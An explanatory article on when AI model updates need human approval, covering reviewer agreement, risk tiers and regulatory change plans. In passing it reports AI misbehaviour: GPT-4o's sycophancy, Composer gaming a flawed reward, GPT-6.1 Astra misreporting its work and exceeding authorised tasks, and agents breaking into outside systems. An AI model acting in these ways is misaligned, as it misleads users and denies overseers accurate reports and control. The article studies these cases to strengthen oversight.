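# Human approval of AI updates that affect empathy and edge-case judgement: reliability and cost

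## Why some outcomes need a human judge

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that answers people or carries out tasks for them. Companies that run agents change them often, by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions (the prompt) or adjusting the scores that guide training. Each change produces a candidate update, which is a new version that has not yet reached users. Software can check many things about a candidate update, such as whether it still solves the arithmetic problems that the old version solved. It is much worse at judging how the agent answers somebody who has just lost a parent, or how it handles a request that its rules do not cover.

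One remedy is an approval gate, which requires a person to approve each candidate update before release. The gate takes reviewers' time and holds back good updates along with bad ones, so it needs a justification. The justification is that some outcomes are "non-deterministic", a term that covers two different problems.

### Unrepeatable answers and missing answer keys

A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually word its answers differently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token and then drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how readily it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, which should make its answers repeatable.

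In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. The AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. This happened because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Once Thinking Machines had made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test the fix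 raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, 2026) measured the same kind of variation in token probabilities. It was significant except where a probability was close to 0 or 1, and about equally large in every model tested.

Run-to-run variation is therefore an engineering problem. Where engineers cannot remove it, testers can run a prompt many times and count the results, but neither step shows which answer is right. The variation in Feynman's case is harmless because both birthplaces are true. A perfectly repeatable chatbot could still send every grieving customer the same cold reply.

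The deeper difficulty is that an open-ended outcome has no reference answer, as a maths problem does, and no tests to pass or fail, as a program does. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) says that such outputs can be valid in several forms and can meet one part of a request while missing another, so no single deterministic criterion can sort them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, says that a program cannot verify correctness in the vast majority of real-world tasks.

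Training against an answer key does little for the qualities that the key leaves out. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained with a verifier, which checks the final answer, and models trained with a reward model, which has learned from preferences to score whole replies. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the verifier-trained models scored 29.9 and 35.1, depending on the training prompts. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3. Training with a reward model on chat prompts raised the score to 61.2, but the prompts mattered too, since a reward model with maths prompts reached only 34.3. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to pick the better reply, so the scores reflect an automated judge's choices and not benefit to users. Still, the large gap means that models learn to handle open-ended requests well mostly from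 judgements that somebody made earlier and a reward model then generalised. If those judgements were poor for people in distress, checking the model against an answer key will not reveal the problem.

### A code fix, a bereavement and a gap in the rules

Automated tests can miss faults in an agent's work, even in coding, where results are easier to check than in most tasks. When an agent edits a program to fix a reported bug, the project's tests pass or fail, but a fix that passes may still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, to review 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions to real bug reports with automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected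 roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others fell short of the project's standards of style.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a human or an agent had written each one. They approved only 68% of these, and METR's "roughly half" already adjusts for that inconsistency. The figure is a poor guide to current agents, because the agents tested had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to comments, and the newest dates from 2025. The study does show that people must judge some things that tests don't cover, and that experienced people judge them inconsistently.

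Most of a reply to a bereaved customer cannot be checked by a test. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which Air Canada did not permit. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees, as Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info* reported. A test that compared the chatbot's answer with the fare policy could have caught this mistake. No such test exists for tone, including whether condolences should come before the fare rules and how long they should be. A brisk reply might suit a mourner who wants to get the booking over with, but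 hurt another.

Written rules are the natural substitute for an answer key, and developers have written long sets of them. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the August 2026 release into 405 rules and had a language model search for pairs that no reply could satisfy together. The model reported 13 candidate pairs, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a parent describes conduct that put her child at risk and then asks, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. Strictly, a reply without the reassurance breaks neither rule, because reassurance is permitted but not required. That still leaves open the hard question of how to be honest with a frightened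 parent and keep her talking.

Rules can also be consistent but too coarse. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and gave them to twelve models. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them, though the requests were hard by design, so this proportion can't be applied to ordinary traffic. In one request, a user in a dangerous situation asks how to build tools for self-defence. OpenAI's models all declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. An automated check against the *Model Spec* passed all of these replies, so the rules excluded the worst answer but could not identify the better of two acceptable ones.

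### Approving an output and approving an update

A person can approve either single outputs or whole updates. Approving an output means reading one reply or proposed action before it takes effect, so a mistake affects only one conversation. Approving an update means deciding about every reply the new version will give. Those replies do not exist yet, so reviewers read a sample and infer from it how often the new version will go wrong. One good reply from a candidate update proves little, because replies vary from run to run and the same prompt might have produced a bad one. Approving outputs takes more work as traffic rises, while approving updates takes more work as updates become more frequent.

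OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an April update that made GPT-4o flatter users, describes how an update reaches users. Developers first turn feedback data, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, into a reward signal, which scores the model's replies. They usually combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. During training, the model replies to prompts, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The new version then goes through automated tests of areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and safety. Experienced staff also talk with it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then receive it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version. If the results look good, the company releases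 the update to everyone.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of its users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the full cycle takes about five hours. They describe automated evaluations before deployment but no step at which a person approves the result. They also report that a flawed reward taught Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

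That repair depended on Cursor being able to measure whether an edit stays in the user's code. Somebody in distress who closes the window after a clumsy reply leaves little evidence that the reply failed. A thumbs-up is ambiguous too because, as OpenAI observes, user feedback can favour agreeable answers. An update that makes the agent worse at such conversations may therefore pass every automated stage of the path.

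A company can require human approval before the trial, before the release, or both. Review before the trial protects the people in it, while reviewers who assess the update after the trial have real conversations to read.

### The gate's errors and the reviewers' agreement

A gate fails when it lets through an update that makes the agent worse (a missed harmful update) or stops one that would have made it better (a false block). The catch rate is the share of harmful updates that a review stops. It means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Reviewers who simply become stricter miss fewer harmful updates but make more false blocks, and they need better evidence to reduce both.

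Companies are also more likely to discover that they released a harmful update than that they blocked a good one. Users may complain about a harmful update, but a blocked update never reaches users, so nobody finds out that it was good. METR's review of previously accepted code gives a rare view of how often people reject good work, though only for single outputs. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had previously accepted. Some of these rejections occurred because the maintainers were working without their usual automated checks. Many were also narrow, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the human-written fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance.

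If maintainers differ like this over code, reviewers of condolences will hardly do better, and whoever runs a gate needs to know by how much they differ. The obvious measure is the percentage of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It overstates their agreement, because two people who handed out verdicts blindly would also coincide some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

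A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two reviewers agree on 74 of 100 replies and each calls half of the replies bad, by chance both would say "bad" on 25 replies (0.5 × 0.5) and "fine" on another 25. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If they still agree on 74 replies but each calls only 20 bad, chance agreement rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. Kappa is lower because 67 of the 74 agreements are on replies both reviewers called fine, and they agree on only 7 bad replies, when chance would produce 4.

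Zhang and colleagues had three AI models judge whether 5,000 replies complied with the *Model Spec*. Pairs of judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, 72% on average. The judges flagged between 35.5% and 48.1% of the replies, and at those rates they would agree about 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, was 0.42. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than oversight, so more careful reading would not have removed them.

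Kappa measures whether reviewers agree, so it can be high even when they make the same mistakes. When bad replies are rare, a few disagreements can lower it substantially, so it is best read alongside the share of replies each reviewer calls bad. When reviewers give scores on a scale instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the intraclass correlation measures agreement in a similar way.

### An invented support chatbot

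In a hypothetical case, a company's support chatbot holds 200,000 conversations a week, 1,000 of them with people in distress. Its training process produces one candidate update a week. The current version gives a bad reply in 4% of the conversations with people in distress, or 40 a week. A harmful update raises that to 10%, or 100 a week, so 60 more people in distress get a bad reply each week it stays live.

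Those 60 are 0.03% of the week's conversations, too few to move an average taken over all users. Percent agreement would not help either, because two reviewers who each marked 4% of the replies as bad at random would agree on 92% of them. A small trial would also be weak evidence. If 1% of users try the update for a week, about ten of their conversations will involve distress. The chance that all ten go well is 35% (0.9 to the tenth power) with the harmful version and 66% with the current one, so a trial with no bad outcomes is only about twice as likely with the current one.

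## Deciding which updates wait for human approval

A company can decide to release an update because of a successful trial, even if the trial reveals little about people in distress. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after good test scores and a successful user trial. It began to withdraw the update four days later. Some of its testers had doubts before the release, and OpenAI's reasons for setting those doubts aside help show which updates should wait for human approval.

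### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI develops many small changes to a model separately, tests each one and then combines them into a single candidate update. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Afterwards, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

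Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and the company A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

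Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its replies were too geared toward prolonging conversations and affirmed what users said in extravagant terms. Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. Three employees told the reporters the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test result.

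OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could settle whether to release the update, although the company had already named sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease, and it chose to rely on the metrics.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's prompt to limit the damage. It started a full rollback on Monday, which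 took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. It restored a version from late March, one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed for making the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour at each launch and to let qualitative signals block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company had used its tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop a launch.

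### What makes an update risky

A company can't put every update through a long human review, and most updates wouldn't benefit from one. The April update had several features that a company could have recognised before release, and each suggests a question to ask about other updates.

Automated tests must measure the quality that the update might damage. Good results on OpenAI's tests revealed little about sycophancy, because none of the tests measured it. A team can find gaps like this by listing each quality that an update could change and the test that measures it. If a quality has no test, a person has to judge it. For a retrained model the list will be long, because training for one behaviour can alter others.

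The list needs regular revision as new tests appear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an October update, includes two entries on mental-health benchmarks, one with simulated users. A company with a good test of how its model treats people in distress can leave more of the checking to software. It first needs people to rate some of the same replies, because a test labelled "mental health" may not measure what those people care about.

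Rolling back an update doesn't undo what the bad version already told people. If a chatbot quotes the wrong refund, the company can usually write to the customer and pay the difference, but it has no such remedy for someone who confided in the chatbot, got a cold answer and left. Sometimes the company can't even withdraw the software, because anyone who has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can keep running it. In 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, and Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

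Where a rollback is possible, the damage depends on how many people use the bad version first:

extra bad replies = affected conversations per week × increase in the bad-reply rate × share of users with the update × weeks until rollback

If a harmful update reaches all users of the hypothetical support chatbot and the company takes four days to withdraw it, about 34 more people in distress get a bad reply (1,000 × 0.06 × 1 × 4/7). If the company takes six weeks, 360 more do.

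OpenAI's short delay is an optimistic estimate for less obvious problems. Anybody could spot the flattery by asking ChatGPT about a silly business plan, and its most vocal users complained right away. Cold replies in half a percent of conversations would attract much less attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A company that doesn't look for a problem should assume it will take weeks to notice it.

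Changes to the reward signal deserve particular suspicion because they can harm the model and also make its test results unreliable. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the April update had been trained partly on the same kind of clicks. If users approved of flattery during training, they would approve of it in the tests too, so the good test results were weak evidence that the model had improved. A test is an independent check only if it measures something that training did not reward.

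Changes that are harmless separately can also do harm together. A team could test all four combinations of three changes (three pairs and one set of three), but not all 1,013 combinations of ten. Reviewers should therefore judge the finished candidate update, with all its changes in place, even if every part has passed its own tests.

Small changes also add up from one update to the next. Suppose that each weekly update to the support chatbot raises its rate of bad replies by 0.3 percentage points. No reviewer would notice this by comparing the new version with last week's, but after 20 weeks the rate would have risen from 4% to 10%, as much as a harmful update adds in one step. Similarly, a reviewer who compared OpenAI's April update only with its March version would have used a sycophantic model as the standard. Reviewers can address this by also comparing each candidate update with a fixed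 older version that they have examined closely.

All these features can be identified from what developers changed, which is a better basis for sorting updates than the effect they expect. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. A rule that sent reviewers only updates expected to have big effects would have let it through, while one that sent them every change of reward signal would have held it for a closer look.

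### Four levels of approval

These considerations lead to four levels of approval, which differ in when people review the update and how much weight their objections have.

| Level | Updates it suits | What people do | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Tests measure every quality that the update is likely to change, and the company can reverse it quickly | Nothing before release | None, since the tests decide |
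| Release with sampled review | Tests miss a quality, but a limited release keeps the possible harm small | Read conversations from the first users | The company rolls the update back |
| Blocking review | Tests miss a quality, and even a limited release could do serious or lasting harm | Read sample replies before any user gets the update | A manager weighs it against the test results |
| Veto for named experts | As for blocking review, or the update changes the reward signal in a way that also affects the trial's measures | Read sample replies before any user gets the update | The release stops, whatever the test results |

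The company should define "small" with a number before anyone is waiting for a particular update. For example, the owner of the support chatbot might accept at most ten extra bad replies to people in distress before a decision to continue or roll back. The right limit depends on what review costs, a calculation that comes later, but even a rough limit prevents a debate about each release.

The first sample update, which corrects a phone number in the chatbot's prompt, can go out automatically. A program can ask for the number in many different ways and compare the answers with the company's directory. It can also ask a fixed set of other questions to check that nothing else has changed. If the tests miss a mistake, the company can restore the old prompt in minutes.

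The second is a new line in the prompt that limits replies to 60 words. Software can count the words, but it can't judge whether 60 are enough to offer condolences and explain a refund. If the company gives the new prompt to 10% of users for a week, about 100 of their conversations will involve distress. If the update is harmful, about ten of those will go badly instead of four. Six extra bad replies are within the limit, so the company can release the update to this group and have reviewers read all 100 conversations. If it gave the new prompt to everybody at once, a week's delay in noticing the harm would mean 60 extra bad replies, so the update would need a blocking review.

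The third update retrains the chatbot with an added reward for thumbs-up clicks, much as OpenAI did. Only 0.5% of the chatbot's conversations involve people in distress, so even if they clicked as often as everyone else, 99.5% of the clicks would come from other conversations, and training would fit the chatbot to customers with lost parcels and billing questions. A limited trial would keep the number of bad replies down, but its thumbs-up counts would favour the update because nearly all of them would come from those same kinds of customers. A manager who weighed the reviewers' objection against those counts would be relying on the same kind of feedback twice, first in training and then in approval. This update therefore belongs at the level where experts can veto a release.

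Cursor's cycle of about five hours would leave reviewers little time to read anything, so a team working at that pace must either make only changes that suit the two lower levels or slow down for the others.

Developers who want to release an update have a reason to place it at a low level. A simple safeguard is to let anyone involved move an update up a level, but let only someone outside the development team move it down.

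### Whether experts should have a veto

OpenAI's testers were right in April 2025, but one correct warning does not show how often testers with a veto would catch bad updates or block good ones. The case became public because the update failed. OpenAI would have had no reason to publish an article about testers' unease over an earlier update that users went on to enjoy. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it did not say in its article how the testers felt about the others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether Model Behavior objected to the March version, which also turned out to be sycophantic.

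Suppose that five of the support chatbot's 52 updates in a year are harmful and that the experts object to four of those five. If they also object to five of the 47 good updates, four of their nine vetoes are right. If they object to 19 of the good updates, only four of their 23 vetoes are right. The story of the GPT-4o update is equally consistent with both cases, but in the second the experts would hold up more than a third of the year's releases.

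A company could measure the difference by asking its experts to record a verdict on each update before release for a year, without letting the verdicts affect what it releases. If the experts objected to 5 of 47 good updates and 4 of 5 harmful ones, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 5% to 23% for the long-run false alarm rate and about 38% to 96% for the catch rate. The catch rate would remain very uncertain because a year would include so few harmful updates. The company would also have released all five harmful updates, which is a serious drawback of this method.

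The argument for a veto depends less on the experts' record than on what happens without a veto. People who object to a model's tone have to argue against figures tied directly to the company's income, and this pressure continued after OpenAI's promises of May 2025. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder and that the change felt like losing a friend. In October, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Under this kind of pressure, reviewers who can object but not veto will often be overruled, even when they are right.

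The complaints about GPT-5 also support the opposite view. People disagree about how warm a chatbot should be, and an expert's sense that a model feels off may just reflect a different taste. A veto would let a few employees impose their taste on everybody. They might also become too cautious, because colleagues will remember a harmful update they approved but never learn about a good one they blocked.

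A temporary veto deals with much of this. The expert describes what seems wrong and cites replies that show it, and the company has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to test the suspicion. If the test confirms it, the update goes back for repair. If the test finds nothing, the release goes ahead unless a second expert independently finds the same fault. In April 2025 this would have forced Model Behavior to state its complaint precisely, and Anthropic's earlier work had shown that such a complaint could be tested. The release would have been delayed briefly. When nobody yet knows how to test for a fault, the second expert's opinion is the only check, and its value depends on how well experts agree.

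OpenAI has committed to weighing quantitative and qualitative signals at each launch. This amounts to a blocking review but falls short of a veto. The commitment doesn't specify who weighs the signals or how strong an objection has to be.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI blocked a release because of the model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on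 how it reported its work.

Blocking the new version meant forgoing at least one improvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that kept within its limits. Persistence and overstepping limits are plausibly connected, since an agent that tries harder to finish a job may also be more willing to use a tool without permission.

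However, OpenAI could still build on the work. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so users waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new version than OpenAI had planned.

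This case shows that a leading company will hold back a major product because of its behaviour, as OpenAI had promised in 2025. It is poor evidence for trusting hunches, because the tests measured the qualities at risk and the results were bad, so nobody had to decide whether a hunch should outweigh good results. Circumstances had also changed since April 2025. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into outside systems, the company had paused training of its most capable models, and it was under far more scrutiny.

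It is also hard to establish whether the block was correct, since the public never used GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as finding that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its companion model Sol performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released them anyway. A bar of this kind sets how much of a fault a company will accept in return for other improvements, and somebody has to choose that level even when a test measures the fault.

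For agents that act on other computer systems, a check before public release may come too late, because they can do damage while staff are testing or using them internally. OpenAI therefore introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use from starting when it developed GPT-6 Astra. A support chatbot that only writes replies does not need such an early check, but one that can issue refunds or close accounts might.

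### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Medical device regulators also have to decide which software updates need a new review, and they approve some changes in advance. In the United States, a device maker usually needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission.

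The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For instance, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit in advance to releasing the new version only if it missed no more strokes than the old one on a separate set of scans. FDA staff would have reviewed the method beforehand, and whether each update was released would then depend on its test results.

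The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

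Article 14 of the same Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. People must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article does not require anybody to approve an update. A provider could therefore have staff ready to overrule single decisions, as Article 14 requires, and still release a predetermined update that no person has examined. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

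An ordinary support chatbot falls outside both sets of rules, but the company that owns it can copy the method by writing down which changes may go out automatically, which tests they must pass and what result will trigger a rollback. Corrections to phone numbers and opening hours fit such a plan easily. A limit on the length of replies might fit after reviewers have compared several limits and approved a range. The thumbs-up reward does not fit, because the plan needs a test and a pass mark set in advance, and the company has neither for a reply to somebody in mourning.

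## Designing the review: the question, the reviewers and the sample

A company that holds an update for review must choose what to ask the reviewers, whom to recruit and which replies to show them. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers were uneasy about an update, and asking them directly about flattery might have recorded that unease as a test result.

### What reviewers can judge in a text

Reviewers can observe empathic communication in a chatbot's replies: whether a reply acknowledges the customer's feelings, asks about them, dismisses them or goes straight to the refund rules. Psychologists often treat empathy as a trait, a person's ability to understand what somebody else feels, but reviewers can't observe such a trait in a chatbot.

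Even in people, being empathic doesn't guarantee communicating empathy well. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a relative. Another model scored their messages. Participants' self-rated empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. Although the experiment didn't test how well people judge empathy, it is a reason to choose reviewers by their ratings on a trial set instead of by how caring they seem.

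*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study of how reliably people judge empathic communication. It used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support, 50 from each of four collections. Each collection had its own rating framework, with 21 questions in all across the four. Three experts answered them: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of the professors. All three also co-wrote the study. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the same conversations.

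The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a near miss on a rating scale as partial agreement. A two-point difference counts four times as heavily as a one-point difference. Across the 21 questions, the median was 0.58 between pairs of experts. It was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. (The study's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its table of results supports 0.33.)

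The model's 0.60 does not make it a better judge than an expert. It was compared with the median of three ratings, which is steadier than one person's rating and so easier to match, while the experts were compared with each other. The experts' 0.58 could be too high or too low. One of them had trained with another, which may have raised their agreement. But all three answered the questions with almost no practice, whereas researchers in this field usually train raters until they agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard 0.58 as a conservative estimate of what experts can reach.

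*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the replies for soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way of seeing the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was in the wrong). Two clinically trained raters scored 60 of the replies. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and only 0.40 for endorsing (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Each model's agreement with the experts' average was between 0.63 and 0.72. The newer models' results were similar to those of the older ones, although 60 replies is a small sample.

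### Wording the questions

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question. EPITOME, one of the four frameworks, includes the question "Does the response make an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?", on which the experts' median kappa was 0.76. On another EPITOME question, "Does the response communicate an understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings?", it was 0.29. Kumar and colleagues attribute such gaps to what raters can see. An attempt to explore is usually a question, visible in the text, but raters have to infer understanding.

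On understanding, however, one of the three pairs of experts reached a kappa of 0.62, while the other two had kappas of 0.26 and 0.29. That would fit a single expert who read the question differently, and a company can fix this with a definition and some practice. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) gives some support to this. Its raters were psychology students trained on a written coding scheme, and a language model agreed with them as well on interpretation, which covers expressed understanding, as on exploration (intraclass correlations of 0.749 and 0.732).

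Other results in the 2025 study also complicate the rule that only visible behaviour gives reliable ratings. For the Perceived Empathy framework, experts had to guess how far a reply would make the other person feel understood, validated, accepted and so on. Yet they agreed fairly well, with a median kappa of 0.60 for "understood". Their answers to eight of the nine questions also overlapped so much that the questions were largely redundant. Each expert probably formed one general impression of the reply and used it to answer all nine. Experts can evidently share such an impression, and a review can use it, but developers can't tell from it what to repair.

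Reviewers also need few answer options. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long answers to medical questions, found that a "partially agree" option added variability without adding anything useful. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts classified how models respond when a user disputes their claims. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.91 on whether the model explicitly apologised, but 0.54 on a four-way question about what became of the disputed claim. An automated judge matched the experts' shared answer to that question 45% of the time. When the researchers reduced the four options to two (the model kept its claim or dropped it), the judge matched 85% of the time. Some of that rise is expected because fewer options leave fewer ways to be wrong.

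Raters agree least when they score broad qualities such as "naturalness". *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) describes simulated patients for medical students to practise on. Human raters scored 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and their intraclass correlations were 0.13, −0.13 and −0.04, no better than chance. Twelve dialogues is a very small sample, and intraclass correlation also falls towards zero when the items hardly differ in quality, which may have been the case here.

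Chi and colleagues split each judgement in two. A reviewer first says whether a behaviour is present in the reply and, only if it is, rates its severity from 1 to 4. This suits rare faults, because weighted kappa becomes unstable when nearly every rating is zero. It also shows whether a reviewer missed a fault, and so needs better instructions, or saw it and thought it mild, which may reflect a different view of what matters.

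For the support chatbot, "Is this reply empathic?" could be split into four yes-or-no questions. Does the reply acknowledge the loss or feeling the customer mentioned? Does it minimise that loss or feeling? Does it give advice the customer did not ask for? Does it treat the customer's side of a quarrel as established fact? A reply that does one of these things is not necessarily bad. Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response. Reviewers therefore need a fifth question, whether the company should have sent this reply to this customer. If the answer is "no", the reply counts as bad, and the other four answers explain why.

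### Scoring replies alone or side by side

Reviewers can rate each reply by itself, or they can see the old and new versions' replies to the same message and say which is better. They tend to agree with each other more when they compare replies. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways and agreed more when comparing pairs than when giving scores. Agreement increased most for overall quality, the least clearly defined of the five criteria.

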